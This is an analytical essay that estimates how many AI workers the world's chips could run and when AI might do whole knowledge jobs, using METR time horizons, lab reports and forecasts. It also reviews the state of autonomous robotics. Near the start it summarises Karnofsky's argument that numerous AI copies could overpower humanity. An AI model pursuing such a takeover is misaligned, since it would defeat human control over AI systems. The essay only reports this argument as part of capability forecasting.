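Most published estimates are of how many copies of a human-level AI one developer could run on its own chips when it first has one. An early example is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), which assumes that someone builds an AI around 2036 that can do anything a remote worker can do. Karnofsky took the amount of computing needed to train and run it from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates AI's computing needs by comparison with the brain and other biological systems. Training takes so much more computing than running that the computing used for training could run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

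This compares total amounts of computing, so it does not directly give the number of copies that can run at once. If training took 100 days, the same chips could run 3.65 times as many copies at once, but they would use the same amount of computing in 100 days instead of a year. Karnofsky expected the number to grow quickly into the billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and could find ways to run on fewer of them. He needed only a rough estimate because he wanted to show that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity through numbers.

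Davidson extended his figure of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 (2023) to later generations by assuming that each would have ten times as many weights as the last and train on ten times as much data. Training would then take 100 times as much computing, but generating each token would take only ten times as much, so the training chips could run ten times as many copies. This gave 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. He greatly overestimated the computing needed per token, by a factor of 17 to 100 for GPT-5 if Epoch AI's guess at its size is right. But he also counted a copy as human-equivalent at ten tokens per second, or 288,000 in an eight-hour day, and GPT-5 seems to need several times that for software work.

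Cotra and Piper say in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, an audio version of a blog post, that once a lab has an AI that can fully replace its employees, it could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. For a lab with 1,000 employees, that is 100 million workers.

Aschenbrenner (2024) also estimated about 100 million human-equivalents, for a developer that he expected to reach human-level AI by 2027. He assumed that better algorithms would offset the cost of larger models, because OpenAI had charged no more for GPT-4 at launch than for GPT-3 at launch. He expected the workers to soon run at ten times human speed or more, which would raise the total to at least a billion if the number of copies stayed the same.

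At the speeds Amodei (2024) estimated, each million AI copies on the training cluster would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. Amodei repeated the estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* and said that it matches the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. He noted that slow software or physical processes might hold the copies back, in which case they would finish less work than their thinking speed suggests.

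AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) is the most detailed of these estimates. It projects that the leading company will have 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and use 6% of its computing to run AI researchers. The share is small because extra researchers would help little without computing for their experiments, which use 35%.

The forecast is inconsistent about how many researchers this would support. Its summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 50 million people. Its detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, which is 32 times human speed by the same measure, or 19 million people. Both figures adjust only for thinking speed, although in the forecast the copies are far more capable than any person by then.

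One reader of AI 2027 estimated how many jobs AI could do at an earlier stage of the scenario. In October 2027, the scenario has 330,000 copies of an AI, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. If they also work five times as many hours as people, they could do about 90 million jobs, compared with 4 million in September 2026. At that rate of growth, AI could do all intellectual jobs sometime in 2028. The calculation assumes that an AI trained for research is equally good at everything else.

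### Estimates for the whole world

*Compute as People* starts from tasks on which both people and models were timed. About $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 per hour. Amazon charged about twice that for an hour on an H100, so the essay treats half an hour of H100 time as equal to an hour of expert work. The four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 could therefore do the work of 8 million people, just under 1% of knowledge workers.

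This result depends heavily on the rental price. If an H100 cost $3 per hour, $6 would buy two hours instead of half an hour, and the total would fall to 2 million. On the other hand, the essay counts people working at any given moment. Over a full week, the same chips would do the work of 34 million full-time employees.

The essay then assumes that the cost of inference falls tenfold per year, which takes the number of AI workers from 1% of the number of human knowledge workers in 2025 to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. At that rate, it would pass the world's population in 2028. The projection leaves out growth in the number of chips, which was also doubling every year, so tenfold growth is slightly less extreme than it looks. It is still close to the fast rate, though, and requires employers to be satisfied with a fixed level of ability.

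*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* has a later date, because it expects companies to put all efficiency gains into better models until 2028. Its 6.8 million employees in 2026 grow only as fast as the number of chips, to 12.5 million in 2027. After that, models are good enough for most office work and developers copy their abilities into smaller models. The number then grows roughly four- to fivefold per year until 2031, and more slowly from then on:

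| Year | Chips | Efficiency | AI workers, as published | AI workers, from chips × efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 million | 1 | 6.8 million | 6.8 million |
| 2028 | 20 million | 2.5 | 62 million | 57 million |
| 2030 | 60 million | 14 | 1.4 billion | 950 million |
| 2031 | 100 million | 25 | 5.3 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 2032 | 150 million | 35 | 14 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 2033 | 210 million | 42 | 26 billion | 10 billion |
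| 2035 | 360 million | 52 | 72 billion | 21 billion |

The essay's published totals for AI workers pass the world's population in 2032, but multiplying its figures for chips and efficiency gives parity in 2033. The published totals grow faster than those figures can explain, and by 2035 they are more than three times what the figures imply. Busier data centres may account for some of the difference, since the essay forecasts that they will go from half to over 80% of their capacity, but that adds only a factor of 1.6.

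The essay starts with nearly as few workers as the heavy case, for similar reasons. It assumes that a chip produces at most 375 tokens per second, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 5,600 for short requests and 145 for the longest. It also assumes that each AI employee uses 2.9 million tokens per day, well above the middle case.

It checks its estimate of 6.8 million employees in two other ways. AI companies earn about $90 billion per year, which would pay for 5 to 9 million such employees at the prices of leading models. The roughly 10 gigawatts available for running language models would support 15 million. The revenue figure is weak evidence of how many employees the chips could run, because most of what customers already pay for is not autonomous work.

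According to the essay, the tightest limit on growth is advanced packaging, the process that joins a processor to its memory. Half of the world's packaging capacity in 2026 would supply chips for 75 million digital employees, while half of its electricity would power 2.6 billion. The 75 million figure implies nearly 120 chips per packaged wafer. AI 2027 estimates that a wafer holds only about 28 chips the size of an H100, so the packaging limit may be under 20 million digital employees, about a quarter of the essay's figure.

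### Why so many estimates stop at millions

These estimates look inconsistent with billions of AI workers around 2030, but much of the gap comes from how many chips they count:

| Estimate | Chips | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes (2022) | One developer, about 2036 | Copies that run for a year | Several hundred million |
| Davidson (2023) | One training cluster | Copies at ten tokens per second | 300,000, later 30 million |
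| Aschenbrenner (2024) | One developer, about 2027 | Human-equivalents | 100 million |
| Amodei (2024) | One training cluster, about 2027 | Copies at 10–100 times human speed | Millions |
| AI 2027 (2025) | 6% of one company's, end of 2027 | Copies at about 50 times human speed | 1 million |
| *Compute as People* | The world's, end of 2024 | People's work at any moment | 8 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | The world's inference chips, early 2026 | Agents that work 40 hours per week | 6.8 million |

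AI 2027's million copies, equivalent to 19 to 50 million people, would use only about 1% of the world's AI computing. Using all of it would give 1.9 to 5 billion human-equivalents. The copies run on special inference chips with twice the usual memory bandwidth for their computing power, so ordinary chips would support perhaps half as many, or 1 to 2.5 billion. Human-equivalents could then match the number of people within another two years at 3.4-fold annual growth.

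Denain and colleagues' estimate of 7 million AI workers at OpenAI can be scaled up in the same way. Those workers run on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, and manufacturers had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025, or 42 times as many. All of those chips could run about 290 million workers. If that number grew 3.4-fold a year, it would match the number of people in autumn 2028. The 90% interval around the estimate gives dates from before the end of 2025 to early 2031.

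Scaling up like this assumes that every owner stops all other work, such as training models and ranking advertisements, and runs only AI workers. That is reasonable for estimating how many AI workers the world could run, but it will not happen in practice. The estimates for single companies are therefore better guides to how many workers one organisation might control.

The two estimates for the whole world are low for other reasons. *Compute as People* counts the chips that existed in late 2024, when the total was several times smaller than a year later. The essay on digital employees leaves out training chips, idle capacity and all hours beyond a 40-hour week.

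Millions of AI workers were also enough for most of these analyses. Davidson, Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 focused mainly on whether AI could take over AI research, and Denain and colleagues put the total staff of the leading labs at only about 10,000. Seven million AI workers would outnumber that staff 700 to one, but would equal less than 1% of the world's knowledge workers.

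## When AI systems could do whole knowledge jobs

Chips can replace workers only at tasks the model running on them can do, and for some tasks extra computing makes no difference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of test results, reports how an agent built on GPT-5 did on software tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help with the mixed tasks if someone can tell which attempts worked, but they don't help with the tasks the agent always fails.

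Most jobs include some tasks that AI can do and some that it cannot. If AI does a share p of a job s times as fast as a person, and a person does the rest at the usual speed, then

**speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)**

If AI does nine tenths of a tax lawyer's work in almost no time, the lawyer can handle ten times as many cases. More AI workers would not raise that number, because the remaining tenth now fills the lawyer's whole day. Replacing the lawyer requires AI that can do that tenth too.

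### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of what AI agents can do. METR pays skilled contractors to do a set of tasks and, for each task, averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way.

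*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons at 80% are much shorter. The longest in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

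Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon further. If a model had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours, the same curve would put its 99% horizon at about four minutes. That figure is only an illustration, because METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks to measure. An estimate published with Marcus' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the success rate needed for commercial use without human checks at 95% to 99.9%, depending on the field.

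The best models have become hard to measure because, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January, few tasks in its suite were still too hard for them. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR also estimated, rather than measured, how long many of the longest tasks take people.

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

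*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

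Models did much worse when the work required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Results on real work

A one-week time horizon does not mean that AI can do a week of an employee's work. METR gives three reasons. It measures task length by timing contractors who, much like new hires, know little about the project beforehand. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

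Results from real projects are indeed lower. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on how often agents finish tasks that the company's own researchers give them. The last two rows of this table are rough calculations, from a curve like METR's drawn through the two success rates for each month:

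| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than in METR's tests, but it is far shorter than a working week. The 80% horizon barely changes. The 80% estimates are less reliable than the 50% ones because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

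Naam reached a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, with a fuller analysis. He put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks, since an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark estimates about three to four times as long. Naam also found that the gap is growing, which a fixed difference in timing cannot explain.

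The choice of tasks makes all these figures harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The figures could also understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents get better.

Success also varies widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

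How easily an agent can check its own work seems to explain much of this unevenness. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated in March that the 50% horizon was between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An agent can write tests for such tasks and keep changing its program until it passes them, so mistakes rarely ruin the work. In two very large software projects, Redwood's agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code quality was low. On a hard AI research task, they made only between a few days' and just over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas.

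Developers can also train models more easily on work that a computer can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent acceleration may therefore not extend to work that is harder to check. Redwood thinks models' judgement is improving, but much more slowly than their general skill as agents.

### Dated forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do knowledge work differ by about 20 years. The early ones mostly concern AI companies' own work:

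- **Automated coder.** Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gives the forecasts of two authors of AI 2027. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.
- **Automated researcher.** OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's first report on the subject, set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.
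- **Full automation of AI research.** Redwood's forecast was a probability of just under 30% by the end of 2028, up from about 15%.

The late dates come from a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

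The institute asked how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when this would happen if it does. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. Assuming it happens by 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Without that assumption, the experts' chance by 2039 falls to about 20%, and the year by which they give even odds moves from 2050 to roughly 2057.

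### How much the definitions explain

An automated coder has to replace only one occupation at one company, while the panel's AGI has to beat excellent professionals in every occupation, including those in which success is hard to score, and most of the panel has to agree that it has done so. A forecaster could therefore expect the first in 2028 and the second in the 2040s without contradiction. Kokotajlo and Lifland have a separate category for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and they expect it later than an automated coder. Definitions of AGI also vary between surveys. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the definition on Metaculus, a forecasting site, includes robotics but not the ability to carry out long projects.

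Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. The institute also asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in METR's tests. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The horizon measured in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. It would reach eight hours by about November 2026 if it doubles every four months, and by early 2027 at the old rate of seven months. Progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' date to be right.

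Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028, by contrast, implies that progress speeds up. He assumes that an automated coder requires an 80% horizon of one year of work, or about 2,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings from the May figure. At four months per doubling, that would take until mid-2029. Progress might speed up because, according to Redwood, an agent that reliably notices and fixes its mistakes can keep going almost indefinitely, so each doubling should eventually be easier than the last.

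The panel's short-term forecasts have been too cautious. In the same survey, experts expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The May result came close to both before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, in an earlier tournament, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

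These misses mostly concern tests with clear answers, so they are weaker evidence about work that requires judgement. Forecasters who predicted early dates have also been wrong. Kokotajlo estimates that events have moved about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted, and Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold.

### From individual output to finished work

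Even inside AI companies, where employees have the best models and strong reasons to use them, individuals report much larger gains than the company achieves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, but the two estimates are compatible because, by the formula for a whole job, a 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work only doubles the overall speed.

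METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, used mostly as an assistant. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the faster pace. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's result as a sign that AI could be largely improving itself within a year. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, every estimated date for competence moves earlier.

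At OpenAI, agents already outnumber researchers by one measure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times the May figure. Yet the researchers who worked on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra said that people came up with all its central ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas with an agent.

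OpenAI asked researchers what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. This is a rough measure of how close an automated coder is, because an AI would count as one only if a company would give up all its software engineers to keep it.

Use of AI agents outside AI companies is growing quickly from a low base. Kokotajlo reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of $2.5 billion in February, nine months after its release. That is about $83 per year for each of the world's 30 million software engineers, whereas the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 per day at list prices in October.

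### Review by people

OpenAI's agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. If people have to check everything, their time limits how many AI workers anyone can use:

**AI workers in use = reviewers ÷ hours of review per hour of work**

If checking AI work takes a tenth as long as a person would take to do it, the world's billion knowledge workers could supervise ten billion AI workers, but would have no time for anything else. If checking takes a third as long, they could supervise three billion. To supervise 8.3 billion, they could spend only about seven minutes checking the amount of work a person would do in an hour.

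One reply is that AI systems can check each other. Redwood suggests having several AIs write the tests for a program, so that one faulty test is less likely to ruin the project. This could work well for software with a clear specification. The idea is less convincing for legal strategy or research plans, because checking them requires the same judgement that the models lack. METR's results on designing tests and scoring arguments suggest that current models would review such work poorly. The human reviews that take the most time will probably be the last to disappear.

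### Whether computing or competence comes last

If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right, having enough computing power could easily be the last condition met before AI workers outnumber people. They expect automated coders between 2028 and 2030, while enough computing power for long tasks arrives around 2030 or 2031 if hardware growth holds, and later if electricity runs short. New abilities also tend to appear first in models that are expensive to run, which would push that date back. But coding is only part of knowledge work, so AI could become competent at other jobs after there is enough computing power.

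The panel expects competence to come last by a wide margin. Even the slowest computing projection reaches parity in 2040, ten years before the experts' median date for competence and seven years before the superforecasters'.

Models' results on judgement are weak, so competence is more likely to be the last condition met before AI can do whole jobs across all knowledge work. The panel's record suggests that models will become competent enough well before 2050, but there is too little data on judgement to say how long before. For routine work that is easy to check, models are already competent enough in many cases, and the number of AI workers depends more on how much computing is available and how quickly employers use them.

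## What robots can do without human help, and what they still lack

How much physical work robots can take over depends partly on the share of tasks they can do unaided, which is still small. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks for Epoch AI in February. They left out robots that follow a script or a remote operator, as most industrial robots now in use do. For each task, they judged whichever robot did it best, regardless of its shape.

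| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production: commercial use with proven value | Picking varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
| Pilot: real use in a limited area | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
| Validated in the lab: most of the abilities shown, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
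| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots do best where small errors are harmless or where the owner can design the surroundings to suit them. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods at close to human speed, works in an area without people and calls for help when it cannot handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring the robot to the right place first.

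All the robots in commercial use are specialised, so their success is weak evidence about general-purpose robots. A better sign is transfer, Rivière and Denain's term for doing a task with objects or in places that were not part of the training. They consider the lack of transfer the main bottleneck. Robots have shown it only in laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, showed a robot folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company's tidying model, trained on data from about 104 homes, did almost as well in new homes as a model that had been trained in them.

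Many of the more impressive demonstrations work only after training on the exact task. Physical Intelligence's robot can unlock a door with a key, but it takes about five times as long as a person. It turns the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it learned those particular locks. A robot from Skild AI puts earphones into their charging case, but the company has not shown it doing this with any other object. A factory that needs only one such movement would be better off with a conventional machine.

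Robots can't yet do the tasks near the bottom of the table, either because nobody has combined the necessary skills or because robots still lack some of them. A robot from the humanoid company Figure loads a dishwasher, adds detergent and starts it, but does not handle forks and knives. Physical Intelligence's robots wipe counters and scrub a greasy pan, but no robot has cleaned a whole kitchen. In the closest attempt at furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley positions planks of one type while a person drives in all the screws.

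Rivière and Denain judged robots' reliability from very uneven evidence. The best evidence comes from DYNA Robotics, whose robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4% success rate. DYNA's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The evidence for package sorting is a one-hour video from Figure and a claimed accuracy of 95%. The reliability estimate for warehouse picking, over 99% and possibly 99.9%, comes from interviews with roboticists.

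Underwater robots have no published reliability figures, so Rivière and Denain inferred a reliability well above 99% from years of commercial use. This estimate is reasonable but rough, because customers may keep paying for a robot that fails occasionally if the failures cost little or their own staff can fix them.

They consider speed a smaller problem than transfer, because robots can work 20 hours a day, 2.5 times as long as an eight-hour shift. But they also report that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, so a robot in that range would do only 25% to 83% as much per day as one worker. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can leave the robot folding laundry for an hour and do something else.

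### Telling autonomy from remote control

A video of a robot rarely rules out a human operator. Rivière and Denain note that 1X's Neo, a humanoid sold for household use, watered plants in a demonstration that did not appear to be autonomous. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

The most useful information about a robot demonstration is how often people intervened, so DYNA's claim of zero interventions in 24 hours is more informative than a polished clip. A long uncut video, such as Figure's, shows that the company didn't just pick its best attempt, but an operator could still be controlling the robot off camera. It also matters who put the objects back between attempts, because a robot that needs a person to do this can't work alone. Companies often speed up their videos too, sometimes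 tenfold.

If a robot seems unusually versatile and the company does not explicitly claim that it is autonomous, there is reason to suspect that a person is operating it. A human operator can easily handle an unfamiliar room or an odd request, and both are hard for current robot software.

Cutting a robot's network connection doesn't reliably show whether it can work without human help, because many robots now depend on models in data centres. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that the model runs on cloud servers, so a robot that stops when it goes offline may still be autonomous.

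Many commercial robots are in between, working alone most of the time and getting help when they are stuck. Waymo's robotaxis do this, and so do the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which drop a package a few times an hour. The labour saved depends on how much help they need:

**robots per operator = 60 ÷ (calls for help per hour × minutes per call)**

If each robot needs three one-minute calls per hour, one operator can look after at most 20 robots. If each needs ten three-minute calls per hour, the maximum is two. A fully teleoperated robot needs one operator all the time.

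### How a robot model works

Most of the recent results in handling objects come from robot foundation models, which learn from a broad range of data before developers adapt them to particular tasks. The most common kind, the vision-language-action model, starts as a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text what a mug looks like and what "put it in the sink" means. Developers then extend it to output movements. The resulting model takes in camera images and an instruction, produces motor commands, and repeats this with new images as the robot moves.

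General-purpose robots learn movements mainly from people operating robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the method. The operator either moves one robot while an identical one copies it, or uses a headset and hand controllers. The operator repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings.

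Because this is slow, developers also use other data. Figure and Tesla film people doing chores. Google DeepMind uses Gemini 4 Argon, a general AI model, to generate thousands of simulations from one real scene, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). 1X starts with a model that generates video, then derives the robot's movements from the video. Generalist AI instead trains its models on a large collection of data from real robots.

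A robot that only imitates its human operators is unlikely to become much better than they are, and they are often slow and clumsy because they work through a machine. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, so the robot also learns from its own attempts. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence used this method to raise the success rates and speed of its π\*0.6 model.

Its next major model, π0.7, can also learn from failed or slow attempts. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that developers label these attempts as such instead of throwing them away. While the robot works, a smaller model generates images of what the next intermediate result should look like. Physical Intelligence says π0.7 folds laundry, makes espresso and builds boxes as well as its earlier specialist models, which the company had tuned by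 trial and error.

Broad training seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with single-task models in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. After fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), the broadly trained model matched or outperformed the single-task models on nearly all tasks.

For longer jobs, developers often add a second model that plans the steps and checks whether each one worked. However, Anthropic found that when a general AI model supervises a robot's vision-language-action model, the pair does somewhat worse than the robot model alone, although the best supervisors close most of the gap. The strongest supervisors do improve results on tasks that the robot model cannot do by itself.

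### Success rates in 2026

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed results. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists success rates for the model DeepMind released in July, and DeepMind announced its successor on 10 November, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls its most capable vision-language-action model. The table compares these with results from Physical Intelligence and Figure:

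| Model or company | Robot and task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Humanoid with five-fingered hands: unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Same robot: screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Same robot: close a trash bag | 44% |
| | Same robot: close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Two-fingered grippers: precise insertion | 90% |
| | Two-fingered grippers: general picking and placing | 74% |
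| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Humanoid in two Mercedes-Benz factories: sort metal brackets into trays | 96% |
| Physical Intelligence, late 2025 | Arms with grippers: difficult household tasks, after fine-tuning | 52% on average |
| π0.7 | Industrial arms with no folding data of their own: fold T-shirts | 80% |
| Figure | Humanoid: sort packages for one hour | 95% |

The Mercedes-Benz result is the most impressive because it comes from active production lines. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, took loose brackets from bins and placed them in the order each car needed. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials, the task time or the line speed. With 50 trials, an observed success rate of 96% would be compatible with a true rate of about 86% to 99%. With 1,000 trials, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

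Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, told reporters that getting from 96% to 100% would be difficult, according to UA.News. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics team, said developers have to choose between very high accuracy at specific tasks and the ability to do many different ones.

DeepMind also tested the new model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including tying a bow and using a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task, and the robots were 20% to 30% faster. The increases in success rates are presumably relative, so a robot that used to succeed at a task 36% of the time might now succeed 47% to 72% of the time. That is rapid progress for a few months, but the robots still fail far too often for a household or factory to rely on them.

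The performance of Physical Intelligence's robot depends heavily on its instructions. At first, it succeeded at using an air fryer only 5% of the time. A researcher quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* says the rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how it explained the task. The robot already had the skills, but a customer would not expect to spend half an hour wording instructions for each appliance.

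The model also cannot carry out a long job from one command. For example, it fails when asked to make toast but can do it with step-by-step guidance, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026).

Customers still have to do much of the work of adapting these models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced a trial service for other companies in October, describes the usual process. Customers record demonstrations, train the model on them, test it on their robot, and use its mistakes to decide what to record next. One customer needed four days to get its robot to smooth the edges of small parts. If every new task takes days instead of months, robots could become useful in many more places, but they would not yet be general-purpose in the sense of doing new tasks without retraining.

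Almost all of these numbers come from the companies themselves, and there is no widely accepted test for comparing them. Independent testing is expensive because someone has to supply a real robot and reset the scene after every attempt. RoboArena, a community project, has volunteers compare two models at a time, which ranks the models but does not show how often they would succeed at a given job. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some of RoboArena's volunteer teams often did not complete the evaluations assigned to them.

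An independent figure repeated in many news stories is much less favorable. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index. An average like this depends heavily on which tasks are tested, since the same robot can fold towels well and be unable to cook dinner.

### How much data robots have

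Language models learned from text people had already written, but nobody had a reason to record the motor commands of robots doing housework. Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data reported at the time covered about one year.

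*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) also compares the 15 trillion tokens used to train one of Meta's language models with one of the largest robot datasets, which has about a million episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task. At 30 seconds each, a million episodes would last about a year.

Goldberg remarks that at the current rate of data collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. This shows the size of the gap but is not a forecast, because the rate will not stay the same. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth at the current rate after 17 years. If it grew tenfold every year, that would take six years.

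Simulation and video could help, but Goldberg doubts that either is accurate enough for handling objects. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but grasping depends on friction and on tiny changes in the shape of surfaces, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but the exact movements of hands and objects in three dimensions are difficult to recover from flat images.

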